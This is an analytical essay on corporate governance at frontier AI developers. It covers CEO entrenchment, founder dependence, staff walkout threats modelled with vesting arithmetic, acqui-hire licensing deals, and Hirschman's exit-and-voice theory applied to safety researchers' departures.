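Boards dismiss about 2 per cent of the chief executives of large American companies each year. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, examined whether that is too few. He used *Wall Street Journal* reports to identify the dismissals among departures between 1970 and 2006. In his model, a board gradually learns its chief executive's ability from profits and other signals, and compares him with a replacement of unknown ability. Taylor then calculated how much dismissals would have to cost to explain why they are so rare.

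Taylor's published estimate was that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, gives a much higher figure of $1.3 billion. Only $300 million of that is a real cost to the company, such as severance pay, search fees and upheaval. Taylor calls the remaining $1 billion entrenchment, which covers things that matter to directors but not to shareholders, such as stress or losing a friend and business ally. Both accounts attribute most of the cost to entrenchment. Taylor estimates that without it, boards would dismiss about 13 per cent of chief executives a year, and shareholder value would be 3 per cent higher.

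Taylor's method counts any reluctance to replace an executive as entrenchment if the real costs can't explain it, even when boards have good reasons that the model leaves out. He found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, possibly because directors of prominent companies worry about their own reputations. The leading AI developers are also large and prominent, so boardroom friendships are probably not the main thing protecting their executives.

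Taylor adds that shareholders may be wise to accept some entrenchment in advance, because a friendly board helps to attract a talented executive. An AI developer competing for a handful of possible leaders would have reason to take this argument seriously. But the argument concerns investors' returns, so it offers little guidance on whether a guardian body should also accept entrenchment to attract talent.

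### When the chief executive is suddenly absent

Taylor's figures show that boards are reluctant to replace chief executives, but not whether those executives are worth keeping. Comparing companies that changed leaders with those that didn't is unreliable, because boards usually change leaders when something has already gone wrong. Illness and sudden death are closer to random, so they allow a better comparison.

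Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average level. The effect of other senior managers' stays was about half as large. To check that bad results weren't causing the illnesses, the researchers repeated the analysis with conditions that doctors don't associate with stress, and the effect remained. It was larger for younger chief executives, in fast-growing companies and in industries with highly educated staff, all of which describe AI developers well. But the chief executive's job is only half-done for a few weeks before the same person returns, so the study measures the effect of a temporary absence rather than a permanent replacement.

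A chief executive's death brings in a successor. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. Of these deaths, 152 were sudden, as in a car accident, so the share price had not already adjusted to an illness. After these sudden deaths, shares fell by an average of about 1 per cent over four days, allowing for movements in the wider market, which was not statistically significant. But shares fell by at least 13 per cent in a tenth of the cases and rose by at least 11 per cent in another tenth.

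| Who died, or which company | Average change in share price over four days |
|---|---|
| Founders in the youngest third of chief executives (under 59) | −5.9% |
| Founders in the oldest third (over 65) | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed within the last six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

Investors seem to have judged well. Over the next three years, companies whose shares fell most earned less and were more likely to fail than similar companies, while those whose shares rose most did better. Graham and his colleagues, who also studied sudden deaths, found that returns were about 3 per cent higher when the person who died was powerful, meaning a founder, a long-serving chief executive or one who also chaired the board.

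Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg are founders under 59, and SpaceX and Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time. Based on these measures, their investors should expect to lose money if the founders leave. The size of their companies predicts the opposite, and Jenter and his colleagues found that all these characteristics together explain only a small part of the differences between cases. These averages are a reason to take founders' importance seriously, but they don't show whether any particular founder is worth keeping.

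A rise in the share price after an executive's death doesn't prove that the board should have dismissed him. Shleifer and Vishny point out that customers, suppliers and staff may be loyal to the executive personally. If he dies, the company probably keeps many of those relationships and no longer has to pay him, but if the board dismisses him, he can take them to a rival. So the owners could gain from his death but lose by dismissing him, which is the position an entrenched executive wants to be in.

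### Dependence on named people at AI developers

When SpaceX applied in May 2026 to sell shares to the public, it called Musk the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success," according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). It had no key person insurance on him, which would pay the company if he died or couldn't work. SpaceX also warned investors that Tesla and his other companies diverted his attention, as had his role as a senior adviser to President Trump.

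Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus has about 94 pages on risks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists Dario Amodei's reputation among them. These disclosures are weak evidence of how much a company depends on someone, because lawyers put every plausible danger into a prospectus to protect the company from later lawsuits. Lawyers also rarely estimate how much a departure would cost or whether the company could have avoided the dependence.

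Fundraising is probably the clearest case. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX's offering depended more on hopes of growth and "investor servility to Musk" than on the existing business. The company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times that revenue. If a new chief executive couldn't sustain that price, shareholders would lose money by replacing Musk even if the business ran just as well.

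Computing contracts depend less on the executive personally, because they are in writing and a successor inherits them. Rivals would also rent any spare capacity, so the executive is buying something that others could use too. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, when the company had $131 billion in hand. The rest has to come from revenue or new investors. If those investors care who is in charge, the commitments make that person more costly to replace. Anthropic has seven co-founders who are still involved, though, so it should depend less on any one of them than SpaceX depends on Musk.

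Relations with governments have also become personal. In January 2025 Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Such a connection is useful only while both people are in office and on good terms, and it can become a liability. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

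It isn't clear how much of this dispute concerns Amodei himself and how much would continue under anyone with the same policy. If a successor could end it by giving way, investors might think Amodei easier to replace, while a trustee charged with protecting the mission might think him harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny measure their gap in money, but the relevant gap for a guardian body could be much larger, much smaller or even negative.

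People who join a company because of its founder may feel they work for him more than for the company. Mark Zuckerberg personally approached many of the researchers he wanted for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in 2025. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 depended partly on staff who were prepared to follow him out.

SpaceX also resembles the collections of businesses that Shleifer and Vishny expect executives to assemble. Musk's successor would have to run rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI developer. But Musk owns much of the company and would bear a large part of the cost of any bad acquisition, so under their model he has less reason than most executives to make one. He also has little need to make himself costly to replace, since he would hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the offering, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus.

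Google DeepMind, by contrast, gets its money and chips through its parent company, Alphabet, which also handles most of its dealings with governments. Losing its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might do serious damage to the research, but Alphabet's investors and suppliers would have little reason to leave with him.

### Telling entrenchment from competence

Losing an excellent executive hurts a company even if he is not entrenched. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on an executive's strengths probably benefit the owners too, even though they make him harder to replace. Showing that a company would suffer without its chief executive therefore doesn't establish that he is entrenched. It also matters how the company came to depend on him, and whether he has tried to reduce that dependence.

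Comparing a company's spending with its rivals' helps show whether the spending is a sign of entrenchment. All the leading AI developers buy vast amounts of computing power under very different executives, so buying it is poor evidence of entrenchment. Continuing to fund an unusual technical approach that only the chief executive championed, after the company's own researchers had lost faith in it, would be more suspicious.

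An executive who wants the company to survive his departure will introduce deputies to the main investors, put important promises in writing and help the board get to know possible successors. An entrenched one has reason to avoid all of this. In *OpenAI storm*, a newspaper column about Altman's dismissal, Ram Mohan recommends succession planning for boards that are in awe of "star" chief executives. He notes that OpenAI's directors named an interim replacement and then scrambled to announce another. He argues that boards that come to believe nobody else could do the job are likely to be proved right, presumably because they never prepare anyone. A planned month of leave would be an easy way to test whether an executive is hard to replace. If negotiations stop because nobody else has the contacts, the company could have prevented the problem. If research decisions get worse although the deputies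 have all the same information, the executive's judgement is probably worth a lot.

Competence should also protect an executive only while it lasts. A board that has seen ten good years should forgive one bad year, so Graham's finding that powerful chief executives more often survive poor results may not reflect entrenchment. Competence is a less likely explanation when an executive survives several bad years in a row, particularly if the company's rivals did well in the same years.

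Shleifer and Vishny cite a conjecture by the economists Harry and Linda DeAngelo that owners may want to give managers voting control or generous severance pay, because managers who feel safe have less reason to waste money on making themselves indispensable. If that is right, Zuckerberg has little to gain from making Meta depend on him personally, because his votes already protect him. Altman has no controlling block of votes at OpenAI, so he would have more to gain, though this doesn't mean he has tried to make OpenAI depend on him.

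## How staff who can leave gain a veto

A frontier developer that dismisses its chief executive keeps its model weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up a model), its code, its customer contracts and its right to use rented data centres, but it does not own its researchers' knowledge of how to build the next model. If enough researchers would leave over a decision, they can block it even if they have no vote on it.

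### Ownership as the right to keep people out

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat a firm as a collection of assets, and ownership as the right to stop other people from using them. This right gives the owner of a machine some power over people too, because anyone who will need the machine later has a reason to please the owner.

Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer, a tycoon. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and useless anywhere else. Nobody can write a contract in advance, so they bargain after he has learned it. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives him 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him, since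 another skipper is easy to find. The chef then gets 120, so he learns it.

A researcher's skill in training models is also worth little without tens of thousands of expensive chips, so whoever controls the chips should have a strong hold over the researchers. But Hart and Moore assume that workers cannot use a similar asset elsewhere, and several AI companies now have enough chips to employ a leading researcher.

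Hart and Moore also expect workers to act partly in the interest of whoever will later control their access to the assets. At an AI developer, the chief executive and his deputies usually decide which teams get computing power. Trustees may be able to replace the directors who could replace that executive, but researchers don't get their computing power from trustees.

In this theory, the main advantage of owning a firm is that an owner can dismiss people selectively, whereas a yacht's customer who dislikes the skipper can only stop dealing with the whole yacht. A guardian body with the power to dismiss an executive is in the customer's position if the staff would follow him out, because it cannot remove him and keep everyone else.

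Bengt Holmstrom objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) that the property rights theory of the firm, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Employees rarely own the assets they work with. This matters for AI developers because some person has to decide who uses a company's chips, and that person may own very little of the company.

### Skill that investors can't seize

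Human capital "cannot be bought or sold", as John Moore wrote in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*. In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore (1991) applied this to a lender who finances a project that depends on an entrepreneur's skill. If the entrepreneur walks away, the lender can do no more than take the project's assets.

Suppose the project earns 10 in each of two years, and the assets are worth nothing without the entrepreneur. He can credibly promise to pay the lender 8 for the first year, because the lender could otherwise seize that year's whole 10. He can't also credibly promise 8 for the second year. At the start of that year he would threaten to quit, and the lender would let him keep 5 because the assets would be worthless without him. Hart and Moore conclude that some profitable projects never find financing, because the lender can't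 rely on getting enough back.

Their entrepreneur has no other job to go to. If he could earn 6 a year elsewhere, he would presumably refuse to stay for 5, and the lender's share would fall to 4 at most. Leading AI researchers have this extra bargaining power because they can get well-paid jobs elsewhere.

Power can also come from access to something valuable that the company owns. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that a person who gets access to a critical resource can specialise in it and become hard to replace. They think access can motivate people better than ownership does, because it makes them powerful only if they put in the right work. At an AI developer, an engineer with access to the code and records of large training runs may learn things that nobody has written down. The company has to give some people this access, which gives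 them power.

Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, describe how institutional investors tried to discipline Maurice Saatchi, the chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They had grown used to working with him and would have been less productive without him. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have acted much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, so that fewer relationships depended on him. Boards usually leave such details to management, so management decides who will be indispensable.

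Investors may not notice how much power insiders have until there is a dispute. Coff (1999) points out in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance* that a company can have an advantage over its competitors that never appears in its profits, because employees take the gains as pay and perks. Knowledge is hard for rivals to copy when it depends on relationships among many people and outsiders can't tell which practices produce the results. These same features give insiders a strong bargaining position, especially against investors.

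### How many people have to leave

A researcher who resigns in protest usually changes little, but a hundred who resign together may destroy most of the company's value. For that to happen, each of them has to believe that the others will go too. A simple model with invented figures shows how this works.

A hypothetical AI developer has 100 key researchers. It is worth $90 billion if they all stay and $10 billion if they all leave, and each departure lowers its value by the same amount. Each researcher holds 0.01 per cent of the company in unvested shares, which they lose if they leave before a set date. A rival offers each researcher the same salary plus a package worth $5 million.

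If a fraction q of the researchers leave, the unvested shares of someone who stays are worth 9 − 8q million dollars. Leaving pays when

5 > 9 − 8q

which means when q is more than one half. A researcher who expects everybody else to stay would give up $9 million for $5 million by leaving. One who expects everybody else to go would keep shares worth about $1 million by staying. Both outcomes are stable: either nobody leaves or everybody does.

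More generally, if the unvested shares are worth H when everyone stays and L when everyone leaves, and the outside offer is worth W, the tipping point is

q = (H − W) ÷ (H − L)

Dismissing a popular executive lowers the tipping point even before anyone resigns. Suppose the researchers believe the company would be worth only $70 billion under his successor, even if they all stayed. H then falls from $9 million to $7 million.

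| Outside offer to each researcher | Share who must leave before leaving pays, normally | The same, after the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 87.5% | 83% |
| $5 million | 50% | 33% |
| $7 million | 25% | Any at all |
| $9 million | Any at all | Leaving pays even if nobody else goes |

A researcher's willingness to leave depends on how many colleagues they expect to leave, so a public letter can be powerful even though signing it isn't binding. Each signature makes others more confident that their colleagues would leave. OpenAI's staff used such a letter in November 2023.

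Staff can protect an executive by threatening to leave even if the guardians think they will probably stay. Suppose the guardians think removing the executive would help the mission by 10 units if the staff stayed, and that a mass departure to a rival without any guardian would set it back by 40. If p is the chance of a mass departure, they should remove the executive only if (1 − p) × 10 is more than p × 40, which requires p to be below 20 per cent. This applies even to guardians who care nothing for the company's share price, because the calculation counts only effects on the mission.

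Unlike the researchers in the example, real ones aren't identical. Suppose ten team leaders account for half of the $80 billion that would disappear if everyone left. If those ten leave, the company is worth $50 billion and each remaining researcher's unvested shares are worth $5 million, exactly what the rival is offering. If one more person leaves, the other 89 do better by leaving too. An executive who has the loyalty of ten such people may therefore not need to persuade anyone else.

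Rajan and Zingales note that the threat to leave is weaker at a firm that innovates quickly and has a large core of specialised staff, because departing employees may find their technology out of date by the time they have rebuilt a team. At a frontier developer, that technology could be out of date within months. A walkout could also do less damage if AI systems take over more of the research.

### Why a rival's offer makes the threat credible

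If the rival in the example has enough chips and money for only 20 researchers, the company can't lose more than 20 people to it. The company's value can't fall below $74 billion, or each remaining employee's shares below $7.4 million, so nobody would take the $5 million. The rival needs more than 50 places before staff could gain from a mass departure. An offer with only a few places might attract people who were unhappy anyway, but it doesn't give the staff a collective threat.

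This is why a promise to take everyone has such a large effect. During the dispute at OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to any employee who wanted to leave (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to immediately match any OpenAI employee's pay. In the example, an offer that fully replaced the old package, including unvested shares at their pre-dispute value, would be worth $9 million. After the dismissal, each researcher would gain by leaving, even if no one else left.

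Microsoft could credibly promise to hire the staff because it had computing power as well as money. A bank could have afforded the salaries but would have had no use for most of the researchers' skills. The promise may also cost very little. Hiring all 100 researchers in the example would cost the rival $500 million, but if the board gives in, nobody moves and the rival pays nothing. An investor that already owns part of the company, as Microsoft did, can therefore protect its stake cheaply.

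Rajan and Zingales recommend shares that vest over several years as "glue" to hold a company together. If the researchers' grants in the example were twice as large, the tipping point before any dismissal would rise from 50 to about 81 per cent. But as people leave, the shares lose value and give the remaining staff less reason to stay. Rajan and Zingales warn that widely shared equity makes a firm more fragile in this way, since one mistake gives competitors an opening.

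Large grants also give staff more reason to fight the board. If everyone leaves for the rival, a researcher loses $4 million with the original grants and $13 million with the doubled grants. The larger loss would make researchers much less willing to leave and much more anxious for the board to back down first. Vested shares don't affect the tipping point, because employees keep them when they go, but they increase what everyone who signed the letter would lose if the company collapsed. A board can't tell from the signatures how many people are ready to leave and how many are protecting their savings.

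### When staff side with management

Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, explain why staff may defend a bad boss against dismissal. In their model, a company can get employees to work hard either by supervising them closely or by paying them so well that they fear losing the job. Shareholders bear the expense of high pay, while close supervision takes effort from the manager and makes him less popular.

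Suppose that employees could earn $100,000 elsewhere and would give up $10,000 to avoid working hard. If the manager would catch half of those who slack, a salary of $120,000 is enough to make them work, because slackers then have a 50 per cent chance of losing $20,000. If he would catch only a quarter, the salary has to be $140,000. Close supervision therefore saves $20,000 per employee, of which a manager with 5 per cent of the shares receives $1,000. If avoiding the work of close supervision is worth $3,000 per employee to him, he pays the higher salary. He would supervise closely only if he owned at least 15 per cent. A bidder who bought half the company would gain $10,000 per employee by supervising closely and cutting pay, so the employees prefer the present manager. They also have good reason to trust him to keep pay high, since that suits him best.

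Pagano and Volpin describe two ways employees can protect such a manager. Long-term contracts that a new owner can't renegotiate make the company less attractive to buy. Employees can also act as "white squires" by refusing to sell their shares to the bidder or by lobbying against the bid.

There is some evidence for this alliance. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that when American states passed laws protecting managers from takeovers, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, and companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* reports that, among companies whose managers had made empire-building acquisitions, those with large employee shareholdings were significantly less likely to receive a takeover bid in the next three years. Neither finding comes from AI companies, where pay is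 high mainly because several companies are competing for the same people. High pay at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that its chief executive is buying support.

The reasoning about whom the staff would rather work for still applies. A guardian who wants to delay a release affects employees with large shareholdings much as a bidder who wants to cut pay would. The chief executive who wants faster growth is on their side, even if he owns no shares.

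Staff also care about things other than money, such as freedom to publish or time for safety research. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment* (Cespa and Cestone, 2007) shows how an ineffective chief executive can use similar concerns among environmental campaigners and local communities to keep the job. In 1997 the German steelmaker Thyssen encouraged local politicians and communities to oppose a hostile bid from its competitor Krupp-Hoesch, which withdrew.

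In their model, a manager has some chance of discovering a better project. Suppose the present chief executive finds one 50 per cent of the time and a possible successor would find one 80 per cent of the time. The chief executive personally promises to choose the project that the campaigners like. The successor would choose the most profitable project, which the campaigners also like half the time. The campaigners get what they want with probability 0.5 under the chief executive and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 under the successor, so they defend the chief executive, who is the weaker manager.

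Now suppose a company rule makes any manager choose the campaigners' project half the time, even when it isn't the most profitable. The successor would then give the campaigners what they want with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and they would have no reason to oppose him. Cespa and Cestone conclude that ineffective chief executives will always resist such rules. In an AI developer, the equivalent would be a written guarantee of computing power for safety research, which would outlast the executive who had been promising it. Without that guarantee, researchers who depend on his word have a reason to defend him regardless of how well he runs the company.

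Anthropic's employees may have formal votes as well as the power to leave. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that the founders, who hold a special class of share, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees join them. If that reading is right, the trustees would have to worry about staff siding with the founders in a dispute, even if nobody threatened to resign.

### Pay and movement in 2025 and 2026

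Real offers have been far larger than those in the invented example. In *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, the technology writer 钟 (2026) cites reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years for top researchers, and an average of about $1.5 million in shares for OpenAI's employees. The best-known figure, the $100 million signing bonuses that Altman said in 2025 Meta was offering, is probably exaggerated. Meta's spokesman denied the claim and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making large offers and called them cheap compared with the value such people create.

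Staff pay packages are small next to the cost of computing. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. A hundred packages of $300 million over four years would cost $7.5 billion a year, about 1 per cent of that. 宁明亮Seerning argues that employers pay for what they would lose if a rival hired the person, so the premium goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the moment. The premium would shrink if a different skill became scarcest or if employers ran short of cash. That would weaken the staff's threat to leave, which depends on the outside offer.

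Money attracts researchers more reliably than it keeps them. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI quoted by 宁明亮Seerning. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, and their median time at the company was only 0.8 years. That short median need not mean high turnover. When a company grows that much in a year, most of its staff are new, so the median will be below one year even if nobody leaves.

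Staff also leave in groups, which should worry a board. Meta's superintelligence laboratory hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks, 钟 reports, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared this to a burglary. A February 2026 report by the data company SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic's were to join OpenAI. Within three days in June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two researchers who could have found work almost anywhere. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, went to OpenAI.

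New companies are even more exposed. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because of exhaustion. By 29 July there were reports that she would lead OpenAI's research on AI systems that improve themselves. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) counts four co-founders who left Thinking Machines within a year. It also reports that Dario Amodei has warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, the company's trustees will find newer staff less likely to accept a costly decision for the mission's sake.

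Fewer companies compete for AI researchers in China. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending on training foundation models. Researchers whose skills require large numbers of chips should therefore have less bargaining power, though one rich employer can be enough to give them leverage. The article puts the top pay packages at 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's foundation model team, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

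### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, treats nearly all such clauses as void, with the main exception being for people who sell a business. A researcher there can usually resign and start work for a competitor within days. Since 2024 the state's law has also applied to clauses that employees signed elsewhere. Employers can still sue someone who takes confidential documents or code, but not someone who only brings good judgement to a rival.

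British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Employers can also put staff on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home during a long notice period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had kept some staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them.

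A year's delay reduces the value of an outside offer because the researcher's knowledge goes out of date. If the delay cut the offer in the earlier example from $5 million to $3 million, the tipping point before any dismissal would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. So British law probably makes a mass departure from DeepMind harder to organise than one from a Californian company. But it can't remove the threat, because a researcher on garden leave does no work for either DeepMind or a rival, and no court will order someone to invent things. The clause gives the company time to find replacements, if suitable ones are available.

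Long notice periods also hurt the buyer, who would have to wait a year for the whole team. A blanket offer to London staff during a boardroom dispute would therefore be much less persuasive than the one Microsoft made in San Francisco.

### Hiring the people and licensing the technology

A large company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. It hires the leaders and key staff and pays to license the technology, while the start-up continues to exist. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that these deals can avoid the regulatory review that a purchase may bring. The prices in the table are approximate, and most come from press reports.

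| Start-up | Buyer and date | Payment | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | A small company with a new chief executive, selling to businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | About 100 staff and the chatbot service |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | About 250 staff, whose company the start-up Cognition bought days later |
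| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | The top engineers | A company worth $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| Poolside | Nvidia, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | 109 staff with job offers | The three founders and a company worth $12 billion before the investment |

Investors have usually done reasonably well. Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest profit, and Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion to its backers by the end of 2027. A buyer has good reason to keep investors content, because it needs the start-up's consent to the licence and wants to avoid a lawsuit.

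Staff who aren't hired away have less protection. Their share options may be worthless, 宁明亮Seerning warns, because nobody has bought the company. About half of Google's payment for Windsurf reportedly went to investors and half to the people Google hired. Most other employees received none of it, and shared in the proceeds of a deal only when Cognition bought the remaining business. Within weeks Cognition had laid off about 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave.

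Groq's figures roughly show how much a company can be worth without its best people. Nvidia paid $20 billion for the licence and the engineers, and eight months later investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion. The comparison probably overstates the value of the staff, because Nvidia also paid for the technology. Poolside, where the founders stayed, kept a much higher valuation. But Nvidia was investing in both companies, so these prices don't come from a disinterested buyer.

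These deals are a way round a guardian body's formal powers. The body may have the right to block a merger, but it cannot block resignations. Its board must approve the licence, but if it refuses, the company keeps exclusive use of its technology and may lose the same people anyway, without being paid. Most boards would presumably approve the licence.

钟 reports that the US Federal Trade Commission suggested in 2025 that such arrangements might be unfair competition, and that the Justice Department then investigated the one between Google and Character.AI. Google was still pursuing such deals in August 2026, when it sought the technology and staff of another start-up, Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

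Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The company said a buyer won its platform at auction in December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google's main reason for its $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI was to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found the company. Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years before joining OpenAI.

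## Who speaks up, who leaves and who stays

Researchers who can easily find another job have power over their employer, but only on issues they would quit over. At most AI developers, a minority of people would quit over safety. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* explains why a company can lose that minority quickly, and why the remaining staff may then complain less even though the company has got worse.

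### Why the keenest critics leave first

Hirschman began by asking why competition from trucks hadn't improved Nigeria's state railway, which was losing business even on very long routes, where trains should have had the advantage. He concluded that the trucks were part of the problem because the customers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to them. Public money also covered the railway's losses.

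When quality falls, the customers who care most about quality lose the most, so they leave first if they have somewhere to go. When a price rises, everyone pays the same extra amount, and the customers who barely wanted the product leave first.

Suppose an AI developer with 100 researchers cuts back its safety testing. Ten of them dislike the change as much as losing $400,000, thirty as much as losing $100,000, and sixty as much as losing $20,000. Changing jobs would be as bad for each researcher as losing $200,000, so only the first ten leave. The company loses a tenth of its researchers, but the average strength of objection among its staff falls by 43 per cent, from $82,000 to about $47,000.

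Loyalty changes the result. If the ten were so attached to their colleagues and the company's mission that leaving would feel like losing another $300,000, they would stay and argue. Management would also have a reason to listen, because they would leave if a further cut raised their loss above $500,000. Hirschman thought that voice works best when leaving is possible but not too easy, because managers can ignore critics who have nowhere to go, while those who can leave easily do so before anyone has answered them.

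Hirschman added that when an organisation's output affects everyone, members can't escape it by leaving. Someone who resigns from a government over a war still lives with the war. Members of such organisations may stay longer than they should, because the worse things get, the more they feel they have to stay to prevent something even worse. He had in mind the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs, where colleagues heard them politely and discounted what they said.

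Hirschman later revised the idea that exit weakens voice. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he wrote that East Germany had fitted his theory for decades. Roughly three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, which rid the government of many likely opponents. In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Those who remained filled the streets of Leipzig, some chanting that they were staying. People who leave quietly, one at a time, take their complaints with them, but in 1989 so many left at once that their private decisions became a public event, which shocked even loyal citizens into protest.

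### Leaving to start a rival

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues the next year. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out your own. OpenAI's board also lost a critical voice as a result of his departure. Holden Karnofsky, who led a grant-making organisation that had pledged OpenAI $30 million, gave up his seat in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was one of Anthropic's founders.

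OpenAI continued developing commercial products and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its safety-minded staff could now easily leave for Anthropic instead of staying and complaining, just as the railway's customers had been able to switch to trucks.

Anthropic's founders may still have influenced OpenAI as competitors. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. In *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both companies, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which can help to justify pushing ahead.

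### The resignations of 2024 and the price of talking

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a team of about twenty people working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. By then at least seven people who worked on safety had left OpenAI in six months, some because the company fired them.

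OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Later that month its board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release, and Altman sat on it until September. The timing suggests that the resignations hastened the committee's creation, though OpenAI announced it together with the news that it had started training its next model. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Hirschman's original theory fits this episode well, since the people with the strongest objections went to the nearest alternative and OpenAI lost the team that had voiced those objections.

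Leike explained why he was leaving, which many others could not afford to do. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

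Someone in Kokotajlo's position could lose $2 million by explaining why they left, but not by leaving in silence. The agreements therefore made it harder for exit to strengthen voice, as it had in East Germany, because remaining employees wouldn't learn what had worried those who left.

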